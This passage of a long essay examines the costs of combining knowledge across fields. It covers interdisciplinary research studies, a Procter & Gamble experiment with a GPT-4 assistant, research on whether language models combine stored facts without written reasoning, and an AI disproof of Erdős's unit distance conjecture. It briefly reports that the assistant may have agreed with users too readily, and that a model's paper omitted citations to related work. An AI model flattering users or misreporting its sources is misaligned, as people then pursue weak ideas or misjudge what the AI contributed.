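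Working repeatedly with the same co-authors reduced the loss, as one would expect if people gradually build what Grant called common knowledge. The loss was also smaller in fields that were becoming more interdisciplinary. In a survey about 68 of the papers, researchers reported less clear and more difficult communication when working on the more interdisciplinary papers, though these differences were only marginally significant.

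Journals do not seem to be the main obstacle. Among 711 articles in two journals, time under review was not significantly related to how interdisciplinary an article was. Interdisciplinary working papers were also no less likely to be published. Most of the delay therefore probably occurs before submission, while scientists plan and carry out the research.

Part of that delay arises even without a team. Leahey and David McBee interviewed 18 historians, philosophers and literary scholars who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. Scholars in these subjects usually work alone, without team meetings or misunderstandings to slow them down, yet about 16 of the 18 described extra mental effort and about 14 said the work took longer.

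The 18 scholars interviewed learned a second field themselves, as Becker and Murphy's historians and economists did, so they did not have to coordinate with a specialist. This took study time that specialization is supposed to save. All of them had won a fellowship and already had tenure, so the interviews leave out younger scholars who gave up on a second field.

### When a cheap sensor replaced a specialist

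If learning another field takes so much time, a tool that contains some of its knowledge should change who needs to work with whom. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) studies one such tool, the Kinect, a motion sensor that Microsoft launched for its Xbox game console in 2010. Hackers soon made it work with ordinary computers, and motion sensing suddenly became much cheaper for researchers.

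Scientists who buy better equipment may be the ones who were already planning more ambitious projects. In this case, however, the price of motion sensing fell because of a hack outside their laboratories, so Teodoridis could treat the hack as an external shock to that price.

She found that the cheaper technology partly replaced specialists in the area and brought in specialists from other areas, who worked with researchers with broader knowledge. For example, before the hack, a physiotherapist who wanted to measure how patients walk after a knee operation would have needed an expert in motion sensing to build a system. Afterwards, an engineer with a general knowledge of computing could connect a Kinect and work out with the physiotherapist what to measure.

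This fits Demsetz's argument that people can use knowledge by buying a product. The sensor contained enough expertise that a team did not need the expert who would once have supplied it. But somebody still had to understand both the physiotherapist's question and what the sensor could do. Cheaper technology therefore reduced the need for one kind of specialist and made generalists more useful as go-betweens.

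The outside shock does not remove every selection problem. A cheap sensor makes some new projects possible, and these may need different people. Some of the change in teams could therefore come from scientists asking different questions, rather than from the old questions becoming easier to answer.

### An AI assistant in place of a colleague

Unlike a Kinect, which supplies knowledge of one technique, a language model can supply some knowledge of almost any specialty. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether such a model could take the place of a colleague from another department. They ran the experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The 791 participants included people from research and development, who know how to make products, and from the commercial side, who know how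 to sell them.

Each participant spent a day on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Every pair had one person from each department and worked by video call. Participants with the tool first had an hour of training. Experts then scored the proposals for quality without knowing whether the work had been done alone, in a pair or with AI.

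The table compares the results. The gains in quality are in standard deviations of the scores of people who worked alone without AI.

| Who worked on the proposal | Gain in average quality | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it, using half the staff time. Adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference to average performance. The colleague may have helped produce outstanding proposals, since pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, but this difference was only marginally significant.

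Because AI and partners were assigned at random, the gains do not simply reflect abler people choosing to use AI or to work together. This makes the experiment stronger causal evidence than any of the studies of scientists. It does not settle how much of the gain came from AI replacing a colleague, but *The Cybernetic Teammate* includes a rough estimate. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 but that of pairs' work by only 0.15. Since pairs already had a colleague, about 40 percent of the individual gain probably came from help that is useful to anyone, and about 60 percent from AI doing part of what a colleague would have done.

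Pairs are also a fairly low standard of comparison. If two people work separately, the company gets two proposals and can use the better one. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two would on average score about 0.56 standard deviations above a typical lone proposal, more than twice the gain from working as a pair. The true advantage would be smaller because the experts' scores are partly due to chance. But the calculation suggests that the pairs, who were mostly strangers, lost much of their potential by working together.

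### Whether people still thought like their departments

The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, research and development staff tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff tended to propose marketable ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the more balanced proposals were no worse.

Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either mostly technical or mostly commercial, probably because one partner dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the technical and the commercial, without splitting into two groups. Having both kinds of knowledge in a pair was therefore not enough to integrate them, but AI seems to have made it easier to use both.

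Another explanation is that the model tends to write balanced proposals regardless of who uses it. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the sentences the AI had written. If the balance came mainly from the model, the proposals may have contained less of what each person knew from experience on the job. The experiment does not show whether this happened, because the ratings measure how technical a proposal was, not whose knowledge it used.

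Among people with little experience of developing products, working alone with AI raised quality by 0.32 standard deviations, while working in a pair without AI raised it by only 0.02. The estimate for pairs is very imprecise, but it fits the idea that the AI supplied general knowledge of the task that neither partner had.

### Which costs remained

Procter & Gamble's executives had told the researchers that the two departments struggled to find times to meet, and that cultural differences between them made early work on new products worse. AI let employees avoid both problems when drafting a first proposal. They could ask a basic question about chemistry or pricing without waiting for a colleague or learning how the other department talked.

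Each person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while those using AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The ideas chosen with AI were still better because the starting ideas were better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model may have agreed with people too readily, or that people found it harder to judge ideas they had not fully worked out themselves. Either problem would matter in research, where one person working with an agreeable assistant could spend months on a bad idea.

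The workshop also ended before many coordination costs arise. Nobody had to build the product, discover that two parts did not fit, or revise the plan after a failed test. Neither department had to give up a way of working, as GE's engineers did in Carlile's account of jet engines. An assistant can explain to a chemist why customers dislike a package, but the packaging department still has to agree to change it.

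GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and most participants had little practice with such tools. A newer model would probably supply more expert knowledge and might be better at comparing ideas. That could save a scientist entering a new field much of the reading time that Leahey's scholars described. But the scientist would still have to recognize wrong answers, which is hardest in an unfamiliar field.

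## Whether a language model can combine the facts it stores

The AI tool in the Procter & Gamble experiment stored knowledge of both chemistry and marketing in its weights, but a model may not combine the knowledge it stores. A doctor may know that a drug thins the blood and that a patient has surgery tomorrow, and still forget to stop the drug. Researchers look for similar lapses in language models by asking two-hop questions, which require joining two known facts through a link that the question does not name.

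One example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" The link is Steven Spielberg, whom the question doesn't name. A model has to know that he directed the film and that he was born in 1946. Asking instead for the capital of the country where the director was born would make it a three-hop question.

A model may write out a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before its answer. It would first write that Spielberg directed *Jaws* and then recall his birth year. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out the link internally. Most of the experiments below forbid written steps, because the researchers wanted to know how well a model can combine stored facts without them.

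Answering immediately is hard partly because a model processes text in a fixed series of stages called layers. Early layers have to identify Spielberg before later layers can look up his birth year. If the model stores the birth year only in an early layer, it has already passed that layer by the time it identifies Spielberg.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model combined the facts, either. Its training text may have included an article that mentioned both *Jaws* and 1946, and it may have learned to associate them directly. A good test has to rule out such shortcuts.

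### The first tests

In 2022, in a paper published the following year, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, that a model gets wrong even though it answers correctly when asked for each fact separately. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and general knowledge, and it finds the gap in newer models too.

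To rule out shortcuts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models (trained them further on new text) on 693 pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included a two-hop question, which requires both facts, and its answer, so that the models could learn how to join facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

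All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts perfectly. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they did not.

Balesni and colleagues then trained one model to store the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in its later ones, but this did not help. The order of storage could not have been the whole problem, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and the models should have answered about half of the questions.

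The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model. They also had some success when only one fact was new. In one version, a model learned that an invented person's favorite programming language was Scala, and had to say who created that person's favorite language. It might already know who created Scala. The model recalled the new facts more than 99 percent of the time and the old ones about 65 percent of the time. If it had always combined the facts it recalled, it should have answered about 64 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered only about 20 percent.

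How well a model combines two facts also depends on the kind of link between them. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used real facts but left out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models combined the facts 80 percent of the time when the link was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to go through 1984, which is linked to a huge number of other facts.

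### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of stored knowledge with knowledge in the context. It tested 15 models of 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, all free for anyone to download, without letting them write out any steps.

One of their two tests used chains of real facts from Wikidata, a free database. They built 200 chains of each length from one to six hops, using relations such as director, founder and birth year. To prevent shortcuts, they removed any chain in which Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbors in the chain.

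They then varied whether the model had to recall the facts from memory or could read them in the prompt. In the memory tests, they first asked the model for each fact separately and dropped the chain if it got any wrong. In the prompt tests, they replaced all the names with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on memory. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations, so the model had to follow the right one from its start.

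Detkov and colleagues give the Wikidata results for three of the models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. With the facts in the prompt, all three answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of the three-hop questions correctly. From memory, they answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-hop questions and at most 12 percent of those with four or more hops, although they had stored every fact involved.

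Accuracy from memory falls faster than it would if each join had the same chance of failing. A model that makes one join 64 percent of the time would make three in a row about 26 percent of the time, more than double the best result at four hops.

Having the facts in the prompt did not remove the limit on longer chains. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81 percent at four hops, 58 percent at five and 29 percent at six. The models did best on long chains when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, which let them use their memory as well. In that case they answered 36 to 71 percent of the six-hop questions correctly, compared with 4 to 29 percent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 percent from memory alone.

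In the other test, which all 15 models took, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron almost always named a direct neighbor of a given point correctly, but named a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. The other 12 models followed the same pattern. Finding a point two steps away is harder than following a chain of facts, because each point has about three neighbors and the model must also rule out direct neighbors. Research literature is probably more like the network, since most findings connect to many others.

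Smaller models struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to 8 billion weights and tested them before training them to follow instructions. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. When asked for the birth year of one of the second three, most models scored barely above the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. The best reached about 50 percent, and most of that gain over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

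Models have to be trained to combine facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends including examples of this early in training, because the skill may be hard to add later. Large models evidently acquire it for short chains of facts.

### A word to say or an entity to read

Balesni and colleagues suspected that a model stores the link in a form that it can output but cannot use as the starting point for another fact. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, November 2026) describes an experiment that supports this and offers a repair. Shi taught models false facts, such as that gelato came from Portugal. One fine-tuned model learned to name Portugal, but when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, it answered "Rome".

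In other cases, a fine-tuned model answers with the intermediate entity that links the two facts. After learning that a band came from England, one model named "England" as the head of state of the band's country. Shi argues that fine-tuning stores the new fact as a word to output, while the next step needs an entity it can use as input.

To test this, Shi recorded the original model's internal state as it read the name of the new link in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal". In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, inserting that state into the fine-tuned version at the point where it should have worked out the link raised accuracy from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Inserting the state for the old link or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent. The fine-tuned model could therefore still take the next step once it had the link in the right form.

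The repair trains the model to produce that form itself. Suppose *h* is the model's internal state, at a chosen layer, after reading "the country where gelato originated". Let *e* be the state of the original model at the same layer after reading "Portugal". Training normally reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. Shi adds two terms to it:

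loss = usual loss + 3 × ( ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖² + *D* )

The first added term is small when the description and the name put the model in nearly the same state. *D* measures how much training changed the states for three other subjects of the same kind, such as other foods, which should stay the same. Before training on the new fact, the first term was typically about 0.70 for the test questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.79, while the repair lowered it to 0.16.

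The table shows the share of 213 two-hop questions that each model answered correctly without writing out its steps. In each question, the new fact supplied the link and the model already had to know the rest. The last column gives the original model's accuracy on the same chains with the true facts.

| Model | New fact, ordinary fine-tuning | New fact, with the repair | Original model's own knowledge |
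|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the model's short reply to either of two versions of the question. Under stricter scoring, the three figures for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35, but the repaired facts still did best. Training the models on extra examples of reasoning with the new facts did about as badly as ordinary fine-tuning. On Balesni and colleagues' test, which pairs one invented fact with one real one, the repair raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.17 to 0.49, out of a possible 0.67.

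The repair may also help with facts that a model already knows. Shi took true facts that Qwen2.5-7B had learned in its original training and rewrote them in the new form. On two-hop questions where the model knew both facts separately, accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89. This suggests that models also store some ordinary knowledge in a form that they can state more easily than they can use.

But all these models are small, with 7 to 14 billion weights, and Shi mostly changed one fact at a time. The repair also made Qwen2.5-7B worse on related facts. Of those it had answered correctly before, it got only 66 percent right afterwards, compared with 42 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to add thousands of new findings to a model could not accept losing a third of the related facts each time.

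### Other explanations and other repairs

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models look up facts one after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, they examined the internal states of two models at each layer. On four-hop questions, they could often detect the final answer in an earlier layer than the intermediate answers that should have led to it. They conclude that early layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and later layers pick out an answer. They did not see this reversed order on two-hop questions, so Shi's account may still hold there.

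In their count of errors, even when Llama 3 8B knew every individual fact a question required, it missed about 41 percent of two-hop questions and 59 percent of those with three or four hops.

The design of the network may be another cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts. The models could learn to answer new two-hop questions, except those whose final step needed a fact that had appeared in training only as a separate statement. The upper layers had been trained to output such facts but not to reason with them. In the *Jaws* example, a model would fail if its training data stated Spielberg's birth year but never included a question that reached it through one of his films. Models may fail in the same way on many research findings, because no text has yet used them as a step toward anything else.

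Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by running the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use facts in the form the model had learned them. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that such a loop was not enough when training included few two-hop examples. They added a step that turns the link back into the form of an ordinary word before the second pass. At their best, two of their three designs then answered 98 to 100 percent of the difficult questions correctly.

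That success depended on training the models to predict only the answers. When Zhang and Chen trained them to predict every word, as developers do with real language models, one of the two designs failed completely. The other learned to combine facts, then partly lost the ability while still remembering the facts, ending between 14 and 86 percent in different runs. A commercial model may therefore lack an ability that appears in a small experiment.

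Another approach is to train a model to reason in its internal states. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that this brought two-hop accuracy close to that of written reasoning while using less computation.

### The strongest models

Commercial models have improved quickly at combining facts without written steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. He chose facts that were unlikely to have appeared together in training data. GPT-4 answered 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, answered 60 percent of them and 34 percent of the three-hop questions. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Google does not let users turn off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt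 counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

Models improved when they had more text to process before answering, even if that text contained no facts. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-hop questions from 46 to 60 percent. The benefit presumably comes from the extra computation.

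Greenblatt also found that models are better at recalling two separate facts than at using one to find the other. Asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts. But when asked to add Euler's age to the number of faces on a cube and name the element with that atomic number, Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini got it right about 80 percent of the time with the extra numbers.

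For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and asked each at least 20 times, without letting the models write out their reasoning. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can handle roughly four or five hops, or linked steps, compared with two or three for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One question requires a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol did so 30 percent of the time.

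Astra's accuracy falls as steps are added to this question. When Subramani described Belgrade only as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent. When he also replaced the Danube with the longest river through the city where Einstein was born, it fell to 20 percent. Sol scored zero on both versions. The test was informal and had few questions, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which used 37 sets of tasks, also found much better results on problems that require one step after another.

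Part of this improvement may come from Astra's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a network that reuses its layers, as in the small experiments, though OpenAI says it limited how far Astra does this. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that a larger ordinary model would also do more computation before each word. The improvement could therefore come from Astra's size, its training or its reuse of layers, and Subramani's test cannot separate their effects.

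### Writing the steps down

In practice, letting a model write out its steps can avoid these failures. Once a model has written "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", the link is in its context, and only a one-hop question remains. Writing also avoids the problem that Shi describes, because the model produces the link as a word and then reads it like any other.

The evidence supports this reply. When they wrote out their steps, the four models that Balesni and colleagues tested went from chance to high accuracy at combining facts they had never seen together. Yang and colleagues also found a large gap between answers with written steps and immediate answers. Detkov and colleagues tested only immediate answers, so they give no scores for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned on.

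A rough calculation shows how much those models might gain by writing out their steps. If a model that did so recalled each fact correctly 97 percent of the time and made no other mistakes, it would answer about 94 percent of two-hop questions, 89 percent of four-hop questions and 83 percent of six-hop questions. Without written steps, the three models answered at most 12 percent of the four-hop questions from memory.

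Most of these questions also need only a sentence or two of written reasoning. When two human specialists combine what they know, they have to find each other, meet and explain their terms. One broad model avoids nearly all of that coordination cost when a question spells out which facts to join, and its weakness at immediate answers hardly matters for such questions.

### Thinking of the link

Research questions seldom specify which facts to combine. The question "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" specifies both steps, finding the director and then the birth year. Suppose instead that a furniture company wants to know why its wax polish turns white in warehouses that are warm by day and cold at night. Chocolate makers know a similar defect, which appears when temperature changes cause the fat to form different crystals. A model may store many facts about both wax and chocolate,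 but the company's question doesn't mention chocolate.

Written reasoning would probably be enough if someone asked how chocolate makers prevent the defect and whether the same method would work for wax. Without such a question, the model has to find the link itself, and whether it does depends partly on how well it connects facts before it writes anything. Its immediate answers therefore still matter.

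The tests suggest that models are weakest at combining facts that people have not already connected, which is where a new connection would be most valuable. Balesni and colleagues note that a model joins facts more easily when people have already put them in the same document. Before Swanson, little in a training text would have connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome. Liu and colleagues compare the early recall of an answer to intuition, but this recall probably also favors things already associated in the training text.

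A model can make up for poor intuition by searching, as Gwern Branwen's day-dreaming loop would, but the computation required depends on whether someone has stated the problem. With 100,000 findings and 1,000 tokens for each check, comparing one stated problem with every finding would take 100 million tokens. If nobody had noticed that there was a question to ask, comparing every finding with every other would take about 5 trillion. The furniture company had a question, so it could afford to check it against every fact a model stores about other industries.

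## Discoveries that joined distant fields inside one system

Mathematicians worked on a problem about points in a plane for almost eighty years without knowing which other field could help solve it. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal language models had disproved the unit distance conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting the problem to a distant branch of number theory. The company had not trained the model specially for mathematics, and was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

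### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbors and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid has more pairs of points at distance 1. In a grid with spacing 1, a point *a* steps across and *b* steps up from another is √(*a*² + *b*²) away. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point has 16 others at a distance of √65, counting all directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these distances into 1, so a large grid of *n* points then has almost 8*n* such pairs.

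To find numbers like 65, mathematicians treat each grid point (*a*, *b*) as a single number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system, called the Gaussian integers. For example, 5 is (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 is (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a number at distance √65 from zero, such as 4 + 7*i*. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 points in all. Including the prime 17 would double the count to 32.

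But each further prime that splits is larger than the last, and the grid has to be big enough to contain the longer distances. Each doubling therefore requires a larger increase in grid size than the one before. Erdős's grid has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant, so the exponent falls toward 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about *n*^(4/3) pairs.

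### Number systems with more symmetry

Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI checked the model's proof and rewrote it. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model replaced the Gaussian integers with whole numbers from larger systems called number fields. A number field consists of the fractions, solutions of polynomial equations such as *i* or √5, and every number that arithmetic can produce from them. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, which is two for *a* + *bi* and four if the field also contains √5.

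Larger fields of the right kind have more symmetry. For example, replacing √5 with −√5 everywhere leaves every sum and product correct. These symmetries give each number several possible positions in the plane. The model used fields in which a number that is one unit from zero in one position is one unit from zero in all of them. It collected numbers whose positions all lay within a fixed range and plotted one position for each.

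A prime can also split into more factors in a larger field. In the Gaussian integers, 101 has one pair of factors, (10 + *i*)(10 − *i*), but in a suitable field of degree 128 it has 64 pairs. Someone who wants more combinations can therefore enlarge the field instead of using ever larger primes.

Suppose each step to a larger field multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of partners each point has at distance 1 by 1.1. After *f* steps there are *n* = 1,000^*f* points, each with 1.1^*f* partners, or about *n*^0.014. The total number of pairs then grows as *n*^1.014. The extra 0.014 in the exponent no longer shrinks as *n* grows, and any fixed excess over 1 disproves the conjecture.

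The drawbacks of a larger field could cancel this gain. Its numbers may factor into primes in more than one way, so only some combinations of factors produce an actual number. Its numbers can also be spread more thinly. But number theorists already knew how to limit both drawbacks. In 1964 Golod and Shafarevich showed how to build infinite sequences of suitable fields, called class field towers, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna later showed how to keep chosen primes splitting at every level of a tower.

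### Why people had not found it

Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems. He lists four conditions that a good mathematician would have had to meet at once to find this construction. The other contributors' accounts of their own experience show how easily people could fail to meet them.

| Condition | What it mainly requires | Who fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a lot of time on the problem | Attention | Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never heard of it |
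| Seriously try to disprove the conjecture | Doubt | Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, but never about disproving it |
| Explore other number fields at length | Patience | Jacob Tsimerman tried number fields but made no progress |
| Know enough class field theory to see that existing results would finish the proof | Breadth | Gowers lacked the background in number theory |

If a hundred people worked hard on the problem and one in ten of them met each of the other three conditions independently, the expected number who met all four would be 0.1. Specialization lowers that number, because people who know discrete geometry are less likely than number theorists to know class field theory. Noga Alon thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but it was a different group of mathematicians who knew the tools.

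Tsimerman's case suggests that breadth alone would not have been enough. He knew the relevant number theory and was looking for a counterexample using number fields of limited degree. He had also thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. The approach involved many choices, such as how large the primes should be, and it was hard to keep any intuition about which would work.

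Will Sawin adds a technical reason for giving up. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more of its numbers. This gives Erdős's original bound whichever field one chooses, so there is no hint that a different field would help. The model instead kept the range fixed and let the field grow.

Shankar reports that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to build a counterexample, moved quickly through ideas from many areas, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. At one point it wrote that the best arrangements might involve numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples. The model got there through long written reasoning, whereas two-hop tests measure immediate recall.

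The system's breadth gave it knowledge of both the problem and the tools, which few people had. Doubt set the direction of its search, and patience kept it searching past the point where Tsimerman stopped. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing, which tests patience. Testing breadth in the same way would be much harder, because it would require a model that had never learned class field theory.

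Wood believes that experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier, told them to look for one and had them spend similar amounts of time on it. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, the main coordination cost was finding out which specialists should talk, which a broad system avoids. She made this judgment after seeing the answer, though, and Tsimerman warns that it is tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Her imagined experts also already know to look for a counterexample.

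### Counting the hints

Gowers proposes a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. It uses the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, encoded so that common advice takes fewer bits. The difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *k* is the length of the hints in bits and *t* is the time the expert then needs. The first term is the number of possible sequences of that length, all of which an expert without hints could try. Ten bits allow 1,024 sequences, and twenty allow more than a million.

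For the unit distance problem, he suggests hints like these:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalize the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but limit the size of the prime factors.

The first hint would take about one bit, since the main alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thinks it should count for more, because it would have surprised nearly everyone. In information theory, advice that an expert gave a 5 percent chance of being right carries about 4.3 bits. Sawin, who gave the third hint, thought it would help a great deal but might still leave hard work to do.

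This measure also helps to separate the model's advantages. Breadth of knowledge shortens the list of hints, since an expert who knows the literature needs none to recall class field towers. Someone with no attachment to the conjecture can easily arrive at the first hint. Patience makes it possible to try the sequences that lead nowhere.

Gowers guesses that the whole list was fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, which used several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He speculates that AI may have a particular advantage on problems that need wide knowledge and a willingness to try unlikely statements, as long as the proofs are not too complex. He also expects AI to solve problems that are harder to explain away.

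### What people added

The model's proof was correct, but people simplified it. The original used several primes and towers whose degree grows by factors of three. The rewritten version uses factors of two, as Victor Wang suggested, and Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime, such as 101, were enough. The main argument now takes a few pages. The nine consider the model's original choice unnecessarily subtle, since results already in the literature allowed a simpler one. The model's broad training did not guarantee that it would use the most convenient result.

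The model had not given a value for the extra part of the exponent, and the nine obtained about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 0.014 by sharpening every step. The 1984 limit allows a value as high as one third. Even with Sawin's improvement, a rough calculation suggests that Erdős's grid gives more pairs for any number of points that a person could write out in digits.

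Wood also noted that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related earlier work. Such omissions make it harder to judge what a model contributed, and they matter to the specialists whose published results made the connection possible.

Other researchers soon used the new link. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others on why a conjecture about sums and products fails for real numbers. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao worries about "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than people can understand them. Nine leading mathematicians worked on this proof, but few proofs are likely to get that much attention.

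### Later results in mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 more problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. Those results therefore involved no coordination between agents. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, roughly estimate that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. That is thousands of times fewer than OpenAI's agents used for the Navier–Stokes problem.

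One discovery joined number theory to the theory of computation. It concerns whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. They had hoped to extend the result to fractions by finding a certain restricted kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof does not need such a formula.

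A proof about waves, announced later that month, also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). Mathematicians already knew that such a result would settle the needle problem, and that the question about equations involved both number theory and computation. These results are major achievements, but the unit distance proof is better evidence that a model can find a link experts had overlooked.

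Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21 percent, which makes it harder to attribute AI's success mainly to patient searches for exceptions. They also note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts. By Gowers's measure, a prompt that names the right field already supplies part of the solution, so it matters what the other prompts contained.

Sometimes a person also guides the model throughout. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), a post on a number theory blog, describes the November 2026 announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof as a record of interaction between a mathematician and Claude. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the person or the model chose the ideas to combine.

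### A training method that two models did not find

Confirming a link between fields takes longer in an experimental science than in mathematics, as the trials of fish oil illustrate. Machine learning is a convenient field for testing whether models can do this kind of research, because its experiments run on computers and don't require patients.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent method that neither model had seen.

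The human researchers had presented that method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Many training methods give a model only a score for each attempt. If the model writes a program that crashes, the score shows that the program failed but not why. The new method also turns the error message into detailed guidance, so the model can learn from its mistakes.

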